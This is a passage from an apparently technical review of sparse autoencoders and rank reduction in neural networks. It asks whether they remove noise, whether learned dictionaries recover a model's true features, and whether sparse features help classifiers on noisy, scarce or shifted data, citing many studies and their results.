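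The case for calling the deleted components noise is weaker on ordinary text. On GPT-J's training data, rank reduction raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0, an increase in loss of about 0.02 to 0.04 nats. The components therefore helped the model predict the next word, the task it had learned.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) argues that feed-forward layers tend to learn which words commonly follow one another, such as "the" after "in", while attention layers pick out information from the context. When the small language model Pythia-1B was given the words "Madrid is located in", rank reduction lowered the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. "The" is a valid next word, since the sentence could continue "the centre of Spain", and it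 is wrong only in a quiz that expects the name of a country.

Chen and colleagues' artificial task supports the same conclusion in a setting where the correct predictions are known. In each sequence, a particular trigger token is followed half the time by a token the model can work out from the context, and half the time by a fixed filler token. A two-layer transformer trained on these sequences correctly learned to predict the filler about half the time. When Chen and colleagues deleted its second feed-forward layer, it predicted the token from the context with a probability of about 0.98. On a test without fillers, the deletion looks like denoising, even though the deleted layer had correctly learned a pattern in the training data. Of the four candidates for noise, rank reduction mostly removed information kept for another task.

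A component's size and apparent randomness are not enough to tell whether it is noise. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) proposes a statistical test that compares a matrix's components with those of a purely random matrix. It applies the test to image classifiers trained with 20% or 40% of the labels wrong, so some of what the networks learned is known to be false. In trained networks, the components with small singular values look mostly random, while a few with large singular values clearly do not. But *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that deleting the weakest tenth of the components from a transformer's feed-forward matrices was surprisingly damaging. That experiment changed the matrices in every layer at once, whereas LASER deletes components only in the one place where doing so helps most.

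### Does the SAE error behave like noise?

In Gurnee's tests on GPT-2 Small, SAE reconstructions did 2 to 4.5 times as much damage as random changes of the same size. This suggests that the SAE error isn't mostly noise that the later layers ignore, because removing such noise should do less damage than a random change.

Weakened features do not explain the gap. When Gurnee rescaled the original activation to the length of the reconstruction, the predictions hardly changed. Errors that build up over many tokens do not explain it either, because replacing the activation at only one token still produced more than twice the KL divergence of a random change, and the gap persisted at the tokens that followed. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on attention outputs, where the KL divergence was 0.9 to 1.7 times the random baseline.

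The weak point of this experiment is the baseline. A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a model uses only half of an activation's 1,000 dimensions. On average, half the squared length of a random change falls in the unused dimensions, while an SAE's error may fall mostly in the used ones. The SAE error would then look unusually harmful even if it were typical of how activations differ.

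Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation on about 2 million tokens. They confirmed Gurnee's result and tried two fairer baselines. One moved the activation along the difference between two other real activations. The other used the difference between two artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones. Both baselines generally changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's reconstruction did. In layer 6 the match was nearly exact at every level of sparsity tested, but other layers differed considerably. Engels and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates what Lee and Heimersheim report.

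The SAE error affects GPT-2 about as much as an ordinary difference of the same size between activations, but it can still be harmful. Interference would probably have a similar effect, because it also lies along the directions in which activations vary. The rise in loss alongside the KL divergence is more informative, because it means the SAEs removed more useful information than noise from GPT-2, if they removed any noise at all.

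End-to-end SAEs, which learn from the model's outputs, behave differently. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation along the error of such an SAE had little effect at first and then a sudden large one. The reconstruction errors of these SAEs tend to be large but have little effect on the output, so the SAEs seem to leave out mainly information that the output doesn't depend on. Removing information that has no effect would not improve the model, because such information can't be harmful noise.

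Engels and colleagues examined the error itself rather than its overall effect, and found that a linear function of the activation could predict 15% to 72% of the error's variance across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The error's squared length was even more predictable, at 70% to 95%. The SAE making everything weaker can't alone explain the linear part, because that part would then point the same way as the activation, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

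An error this predictable could still be noise. Suppose an SAE removed only noise, which was spread evenly over all directions and made up 10% of the activation's variance. A linear function of the activation would then predict 10% of the error, since the activation contains the noise. If the noise were confined to directions that contained nothing else, the function could predict all of it. A high score therefore shows that the error is concentrated in particular directions, which Engels and colleagues interpret as parts of the activation that the SAE mostly fails to learn.

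In the middle layers, larger SAEs with the same number of active features had a smaller linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error. The linear part therefore probably includes features that a larger SAE would find. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and the linear part's features were about 5 percentage points easier to interpret.

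The nonlinear part of the SAE error is the better candidate for noise, because it looks less like a sum of features and does not shrink as SAEs grow. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left this part almost unchanged. But adding it back lowers the loss, so Gemma's later layers evidently use it.

Another result suggests that real activations have a structure that lists of SAE features don't capture. When researchers move a real GPT-2 activation a short way in any direction, the model's output barely changes, but it changes faster beyond that flat region. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features lack this region, even when their statistics resemble those of real ones. The flat region may exist because later layers already suppress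 small disturbances, including interference. If so, using an SAE to remove the same disturbances would improve the model very little.

### Is interference part of the model's computation?

Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) have since measured interference in a trained language model, one connection at a time, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices together to get the direct effect of each token, position or feature on every other unit it can influence, which produced about 331 million "virtual weights". They define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

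One example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It is a side effect of training, because thousands of connections share a pathway with only 256 dimensions and adjusting one also changes others. Other connections outweigh it, so in practice it has little effect.

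Olah and colleagues acknowledge that interference weights are real, in the sense that they describe connections the model has. An explanation that omits them describes a different network, one with enough room to represent its features separately. That network may behave better than the real one, and in unusual situations it may behave very differently.

Adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, are the most serious case. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference is one of their causes. By the estimate for an activation with 768 entries, 50 unrelated features usually produce an error of about 0.26 because their overlaps cancel. An attacker who found 50 features whose overlaps all had the same sign could produce an error of 50 × 0.036, or 1.8, which is more than the reading from a feature that is really present at strength 1. An explanation that left out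 interference would predict that the attack fails.

An idealised explanation can still be the right one for many questions. The formula for modular addition omits a part of the network that more than triples its loss, but it explains why the network can add numbers it never saw together. Including the omitted part would not make that clearer. Interference also differs between training runs, at least in toy models, so it can't explain what networks trained on the same task have in common, although it may explain a particular network's mistakes. Olah and colleagues call interference weights "essentially noise" because they make the loss worse or at least do not improve it, and think that researchers may be able to ignore them when studying alignment. They say this claim needs serious scrutiny and that they are not fully convinced of it.

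An idealised account of a network has to define the interference it leaves out, and Olah and colleagues give two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between each weight and the value it would have in an ideal network without superposition, so even a useful weight can contain some. Under the second, a weight counts as interference if deleting it does not make the loss worse. The second is easier to apply to a real model, but it counts any weight whose deletion improves the loss as interference, so the improvement can't show that superposition caused the problem.

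Turner and colleagues used the second definition and found no clean boundary between helpful and harmful weights. The weights with the strongest effects on the output were almost all helpful, and the best of them had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight of the same type. Among weights with moderate effects, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together. Deleting the 70% with the weakest effects raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. These deletions removed many interference weights with little increase in loss, but they did not improve the model. Deleting only the harmful weights might have improved it, but measuring every weight's effect on the loss would have taken too much computation even in a model this small.

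The result also depends on which units the researchers measured connections between. They took the feed-forward block's features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a block's output from its input. Some of these features still responded to several unrelated things. If one feature combines two concepts, a connection that serves one of them can look like interference whenever the other is present. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would leave far fewer connections to explain.

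## Must a dictionary that denoises well contain the model's own features?

An SAE can improve a model by removing noise even if the features it keeps are not the ones the model uses. Removing noise requires only a good estimate of the underlying signal, and very different dictionaries can give the same estimate.

A dictionary can remove as much noise as one made of the model's own features without containing any of them. Suppose each signal is a weighted sum of two perpendicular features in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so all signals lie in one plane. If each entry has independent noise with variance 1, an observation has an average squared error of 1,000, and projecting it onto the plane reduces the error to 2. Any two directions that span the plane give the same projection, including the true features rotated by 45 degrees within it.

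The SAE that produced the largest gain in PatchTST may have denoised well without containing the model's own features. It had 16 features for an activation with 32 entries, so its reconstructions vary in at most 16 dimensions, and countless other sets of 16 directions could produce the same reconstructions.

Sparsity can sometimes show which dictionary is right. If each feature often appears alone, the true directions can represent it with one active entry, while the rotated ones need two. But if the features always appear together, both dictionaries need two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that reconstruction cannot reliably separate features that always occur together unless researchers add further assumptions.

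### When a sparse code is unique

Even if researchers knew the dictionary, they would still have to work out which of its features produced a given activation. The answer depends on how much the directions overlap. The mutual coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest overlap between any two of its directions, ignoring the sign:

$$\mu=\max_{i\ne j}|d_i\cdot d_j|$$

If a vector has a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries, no other code that sparse gives the same vector. To see why, suppose two different codes with at most k active entries each did give the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most 2k non-zero numbers hⱼ, and the directions weighted by these numbers sum to zero. Let hᵢ be the largest of them in size. Measuring the sum along dᵢ gives

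$$|h_i|=\Big|\sum_{j\ne i}h_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)\Big|\;\le\;(2k-1)\,\mu\,|h_i|$$

so 2k − 1 must be at least 1/μ, which means that k is at least (1 + 1/μ)/2.

For the three directions at 120 degrees, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the rule covers only codes with a single active entry. With two active entries, a vector can have more than one code, since d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃. An ordinary SAE does not allow negative entries, so every vector in that plane has only one code with at most two positive entries.

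Large dictionaries do much worse. If M directions share n dimensions, the squares of all their overlaps, including each direction's overlap with itself, add up to at least M²/n. It follows that

$$\mu\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n\,(M-1)}}$$

For 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, this gives a coherence of at least 0.0355 and a limit of at most 14.6, so the rule covers even the best possible dictionary of this size only up to 14 active features. If the 24,576 directions were random, the largest overlap would be about 0.21, and the rule would cover only two active features. SAEs for language models often have between 32 and several hundred.

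Codes beyond the limit can still be unique, because the limit is set by the worst possible combination of features. For almost every dictionary in 768 dimensions, if a vector has a code with up to 384 active entries, no other code that sparse gives the same vector. But this holds only for exact sums. Two very different codes may give almost the same vector, and a small error is then enough to confuse them. Denoising still works, because either code gives a good estimate of the signal, but we can't tell which features the model was using.

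### When the data determine the dictionary

In practice researchers have to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. A dictionary is identifiable if the data allow only one, apart from the order and scale of its features. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved a general theorem about when this holds. In its simplest form it makes four assumptions:

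- Each signal is a sum of at most k of the m true features.
- No two codes with at most k active entries give the same signal.
- The features occur in varied enough combinations. For any feature, the combinations that contain it must have no other feature in common.
- There are enough samples, with varied strengths, for each of these combinations.

The theorem applies to any other dictionary with m features that approximates every noise-free signal to within a small distance ε, using at most k active features per signal. Its features must match the true ones, up to order and scale, with an error of at most a constant times ε.

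So a good enough denoiser does have to contain the true features. But "good enough" means close to every signal, at the right sparsity and with the right number of features, which is much more than a lower average loss. If the dictionary is larger than the true one, the theorem guarantees fewer of the true features. The number of samples is also a problem. A sufficient number is

$$N=m\,(k-1)\binom{m}{k}+m$$

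For ten features with two active at a time, the theorem needs 460 samples. For 24,576 features with 32 active, it needs about 10¹¹¹. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem has to hold for any data that meet its conditions, but no SAE can rely on the theorem directly.

Other papers prove stronger results by assuming more about the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution for an SAE when the data are so sparse that almost every input contains only one feature, and when no two feature directions have a positive overlap. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) study a training algorithm that keeps adjusting each feature's bias so that the feature is active about as often as intended. They prove that the algorithm finds all the true features if the data come from their statistical model,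 in which activations are sparse sums of features with non-negative strengths. The proof does not show that a language model's activations meet its conditions.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) studied whether two training runs must agree, rather than whether they find the true features. They proved that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct almost every activation well, their features occur in varied combinations, and the features active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular. The last condition concerns only combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate it for a trained SAE. They also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders that share the dictionary can reconstruct equally well and still activate different features on the same input.

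### The limits of a one-step encoder

Full sparse coding searches for the best code for each activation, while an SAE's encoder computes a code in one step. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that such an encoder cannot find the right code for every sparse signal, even where a full search could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

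A small example shows how a ReLU encoder can fail to find the sparsest code. In a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the sparsest code for the activation (t, t) uses only the third direction, with a strength of 1.41t. The sparsest code for (t, 0) uses only the first direction, so the third entry must be zero however large t is. The third entry's weight on the first number therefore cannot be positive, and the same argument applies to (0, t) and the second weight. But the third entry must grow with t on (t, t), which is impossible without a positive weight. A TopK encoder can solve this example because it compares the readings before choosing which to keep.

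A simple encoder may have an advantage, however, because the next layer of the network also reads the activation in a simple way and may be unable to use a feature that only a long search can find. But a language model has many layers and can extract information over several of them. O'Neill and colleagues found that more powerful encoders recovered codes better on artificial data and gave more interpretable features on GPT-2.

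Nelson and colleagues tested whether a better encoder also makes the dictionary more repeatable. On artificial data, an encoder with five steps, together with two other changes, reduced the squared error of a TopK SAE from 0.447 to 0.001 and raised the average similarity between dictionaries from different seeds from 0.61 to 0.999. The results for the language model Pythia-160M were different. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

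| SAE | Squared error | Loss after splicing | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 3.974 | 0.813 |
| Negative entries allowed | 0.177 | 4.004 | 0.873 |
| Penalty on overlapping features | 0.179 | 4.003 | 0.858 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 3.906 | 0.797 |

The SAE that reconstructed best and damaged the model least had the least repeatable dictionary. Across all four SAEs, the lower the spliced loss, the less the dictionaries from different seeds agreed. Four SAEs on one layer are too few to establish a rule, and Nelson and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to difficulties in training. But the table shows that a lower spliced loss does not necessarily mean a more reliable list of features.

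### Denoising photographs

Image processing researchers have long used dictionaries that denoise well. In 2006, Michael Elad and Michal Aharon introduced a popular method based on an algorithm called K-SVD. The method cuts a noisy picture into small overlapping patches and learns a dictionary from them. It then approximates each patch with a few directions from the dictionary and treats the remainder as noise. It averages the approximations where they overlap and blends the result with the noisy picture.

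Researchers test a denoising method by adding noise to a clean picture and measuring how closely the method restores the original. The score depends only on the restored picture, so any dictionary that produces the same restored patches gets the same score. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) compared K-SVD with a learning algorithm that uses an L1 penalty. The two algorithms restored pictures about equally well, although K-SVD left more visible artefacts. Neither algorithm needed to find a true dictionary, and nobody knows whether photographs have one.

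Some evidence suggests that a dictionary that denoises well might have to contain the model's own features. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that many algorithms, trained on different collections of natural images, learn similar small striped patterns, which also resemble what some cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to. This suggests that the features may be canonical, meaning that they belong to the images and not to a particular algorithm. But this evidence comes from comparing the dictionaries, and the quality of the restored pictures could not have provided it.

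### Tests with known features

Researchers can check directly whether a dictionary recovers the true features if they create those features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each sparse autoencoder (SAE) the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

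When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, which chooses the strongest features across a batch of inputs, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, plain TopK, found 99.9%. The coherence rule guarantees recovery for at most five active features in this problem, so TopK's success also shows that recovery can succeed far beyond the guarantee.

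Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four SAE types explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features, and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the signal while missing most of the true features, and the rare features it misses may include the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

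This is a demanding test. A rough rule from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is that recovery needs about k ln(m/k) dimensions, up to a constant. Here k ln(m/k) is 102, and the activations had 100 dimensions. SAEs do better on easier problems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) confirmed on artificial data that SAEs can recover the true features almost perfectly if they have enough features and a suitable L1 penalty. Korznikov and colleagues reply that earlier tests of this kind mostly used about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas real SAEs often have 32 times as many or more.

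In Korznikov's tests, the SAEs failed to find the best dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem, in which a wrong dictionary has a lower training loss than the true one. This happens when an SAE is allowed too few active features per input. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have strength 1. Half of the inputs contain A alone and half contain both, but the SAE can use only one feature per input. With the true dictionary, it reconstructs A exactly and misses B whenever both appear, for an average squared error of 0.5. If it replaces B with the mixed direction A + B, the error is zero.

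Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the same effect with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with a limit of five active features had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Each feature in the trained SAE mixed a true feature with parts of others that tended to appear with it, and with negative parts of those that tended not to. An SAE trained with a limit of 11 found the true directions, but one with a limit of 18 again mixed some of them.

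These features did not overlap, so superposition was not the cause. Denoising can also conflict with interpretation. Fewer active features let through less noise, so the number that gives the best predictions may be too small to give the right features. Training with another seed might not expose the error, because the mixtures come from correlations in the data and may appear every time.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right sparsity without knowing the true features. If features are not mixed, most of them should have almost no overlap with a typical activation. In the artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the true number of active features. In Gemma 2 2B, using this method gave about the same sparsity at which single concepts were easiest to detect from a few features. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active features, a fault researchers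 can correct.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers use comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some parts of each SAE at or near random values. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found the model's features, these SAEs should score much worse than normal ones. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features in a middle layer of Gemma.

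| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only one feature, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. A language model's descriptions of the features were also nearly as accurate for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

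The most successful random baseline is only partly random, because training could turn each of its directions by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value). A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the baseline's directions have practically no chance of closely matching a given feature, but training can still align them substantially with it. Explained variance falls much further when the decoder is fixed at random.

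Full training also improved the scores. Fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at concept detection in 21 and causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The results suggest that training improves the scores, but that a dictionary can score well even if none of its directions matches a feature of the model. The scores after splicing have the same weakness. SAEs whose decoders stayed near their random start sometimes preserved Gemma's predictions better than fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type.

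### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A model like this has learned nothing, so its SAE cannot find learned features. Yet in many settings, SAEs reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models', and language models could describe the features about equally well. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained models random noise instead of words, the descriptions were hardly better than chance.

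The likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic appears rarely. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve this structure or even strengthen it, and they found some support for both ideas in small artificial examples.

The features did differ, however. In the random models, they mostly responded to single tokens at every depth. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect of more abstract features. Description scores also distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They say their result does not imply that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. But a readable feature may come from the text, so researchers need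 to compare it with what an SAE finds in an untrained network.

### Disagreement between seeds

If a model has one true list of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE.

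One defence is that a model may have many more features than an SAE can hold, so each run finds a different but genuine selection. In support of this, the features that appeared in only one SAE were often easy to interpret. But the selections are not simple random draws from a common pool. If each run drew 42% of the pool at random, only about 1% of one SAE's features would be missing from all of eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% were missing. Most runs seem to find the same core of features, along with many others that hardly ever recur. Those others could be rare genuine features from a very large pool, or arbitrary ways of dividing up the same activations.

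Another reply is that the amount of disagreement depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement after longer training, in smaller SAEs, and in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Earlier studies of L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Massive activations also cause some of the disagreement, and Delisle and Tan's correction made most of the important features recur. Better training may therefore remove part of the problem, but the field has been moving toward larger SAEs, where Paulo and Belrose found less agreement.

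Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are the model's own, because every run could make the same mistake. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a "bare minimum" requirement. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that each type of SAE encoder can detect only concepts arranged in a certain way, which might lead SAEs to share a mistake. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that can be separated from the rest that way. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of features. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, which a single direction cannot capture. In experiments on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that broke their assumptions. Runs with different seeds can therefore produce the same dictionary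 because they share an encoder that cannot represent anything else.

### Structure in the data or in the algorithm?

Some critics think that even a perfectly recovered dictionary could be the wrong description of the model, because sparse features may belong to the data passing through the network while the network computes with something else.

In one thought experiment, a network draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty numbers, such as body size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever these numbers specify. An SAE trained on the fifty numbers, with a large enough dictionary, might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each picture shows only one kind of animal. These features would be sparse, easy to interpret and accurate. But the second half of the network doesn't use the concept of a giraffe, and it would draw a unicorn just as well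 if someone set the numbers correctly.

An SAE like this could improve the drawings. If the first half sometimes got the numbers slightly wrong, the "giraffe" feature would pull them back towards those of a typical giraffe. Common animals would look better, but the SAE would still give a false account of how the network draws. The fault would show up on an unusual request such as a unicorn, which the original network could draw but the spliced one would distort.

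Defenders reply that a language model, unlike the animal network, does thousands of different things, but only a few on any given input. A variable for an animal's height is useless when the model is processing a computer program. The variables the model calculates with are therefore sparse too, even if many are active together within one task. A dictionary's limited size also favours these variables over specific objects. Suppose a model performs 400 tasks with 50 variables each. A dictionary of 24,576 features has room for all 20,000 variables, but not for 1,000 specific objects per task, which would need 400,000 features.

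This reply gets weaker as dictionaries grow. An SAE with 16 million features could give each of those tasks 40,000 features, enough for individual animals to have their own. Larger SAEs often replace a general feature with several specific ones. The reply also rests on an assumption about how language models divide up their work, and the results from random transformers show that sparse, readable features can appear in a network that performs no task.

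The defence is weakest for the forecasting networks where splicing has helped. Each PatchTST model does one task on one dataset and uses the same few dozen numbers for every stretch of the series. That task doesn't require the network's variables to be sparse. An SAE could improve the network's forecasts without finding the variables it uses to make them, by pulling activations towards common patterns in electricity or weather data, as the "giraffe" feature tidies up a drawing.

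## Do sparse features help when data are noisy or scarce?

Sparse features mostly do not help with language models when data are noisy or scarce. If an SAE removes noise, its features should be most useful when labels are scarce, wrong or unbalanced, or when the test data differ from the training data. The largest study of these conditions found no consistent advantage over raw activations. Most positive results come from methods that also use labels or written descriptions to choose the features.

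### Training a new classifier instead of splicing

Splicing tests an SAE on later layers whose weights are fixed, so a gain may depend on a quirk of those layers. Researchers can avoid this by training one classifier on the SAE's features and another on the raw activations, so that each learns to use its own input. They then compare how well the two classifiers predict a label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

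The features contain no information that the activation lacks, so they can help only by making the label easier to learn. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, and with fewer examples than entries, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. A classifier limited to 16 features can fit far fewer, so the limit acts as a regulariser. The SAE has also learned recurring patterns from a huge amount of unlabelled text, and one of the 16 features may match the label.

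### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each labeled with answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, from the layer where ordinary classifiers worked best.

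The SAE classifiers were logistic regressions trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The five baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all using raw activations. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

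For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest AUC on separate validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data, because picking the best of many SAE classifiers by test score would have made SAEs look better than they are. They did this with the baselines alone and again with the SAE classifiers added. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE classifier had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUC. The table shows the four harder conditions.

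| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any level |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data do not represent the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE classifier. The first three results also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

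SAE classifiers did worse on average even in direct comparisons without the selection procedure. This matters because the procedure could have put SAEs at a disadvantage, since each added classifier is another that could do well on the validation data by luck.

SAEs with more active features gave better classifiers, and so did using more of their features. If sparsity removed harmful noise, adding features should eventually make the classifiers worse. However, these comparisons used up to 1,024 examples, and fewer features might work better with smaller samples.

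Anthropic researchers earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE features on one dataset when they used each feature's highest value across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of their own datasets, and the share where SAEs beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use all the tokens, so much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

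### Features that were too narrow

In one of the shifted datasets, the task is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the SAE classifiers had relied on irrelevant features. Removing the features that a language model rated least relevant raised the AUC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it, and did not help on a third.

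A dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is an apparent exception. Three language models voted on the labels for 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from the original label in about 25% of cases. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, as we would expect of a regulariser that keeps a classifier from learning wrong labels.

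But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on those with undisputed labels. A weaker fit to the original labels could explain both results, because a classifier that reproduced every original label would get all the disputed sentences wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

### Better training for shifted data

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAE features less narrow. Sparse SAEs tend to merge patterns that often occur together, so a feature for words starting with S may come to respond only to short words starting with S. To break up these combinations, they replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before running the language model, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations.

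On the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni's study, masking raised the average AUC by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B, but classifiers trained on raw activations still did better. On ordinary test data, masking raised the score of Gemma classifiers using a few features by 4 points when the SAE had 40 active features, but lowered it slightly at 20, 80 and 160.

The SAE had to reconstruct the activation of the masked text, whereas a denoising autoencoder would have to reconstruct that of the original. The SAEs with and without masking were equally sparse, so the improvement came from masking the text, not from sparsity.

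Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that SAEs fail on shifted data because they learn bad dictionaries. They tested new combinations of familiar concepts. For instance, the training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test data pair 1 with 3. On artificial data, searching for the best sparse code of each input recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the true dictionary but fell short of that with the SAE's dictionary.

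A good dictionary could therefore outperform a linear classifier on raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Their dictionary, combined with a search for each input, beat classifiers on raw activations in Pythia-70M. In Gemma 2 2B, it beat TopK SAEs, a weaker baseline, on all eight datasets. These results suggest that sparse coding can help even where standard SAEs do not.

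### Positive results outside language

Protein research provides a better case for SAEs when labels are scarce. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui and Talreja (2025) predicted how well protein variants work from as few as 24 labelled sequences. SAE features consistently matched or beat the activations of the protein model ESM2. This may be because proteins have recurring motifs that affect their function, so a feature for a motif may be close to what the label measures.

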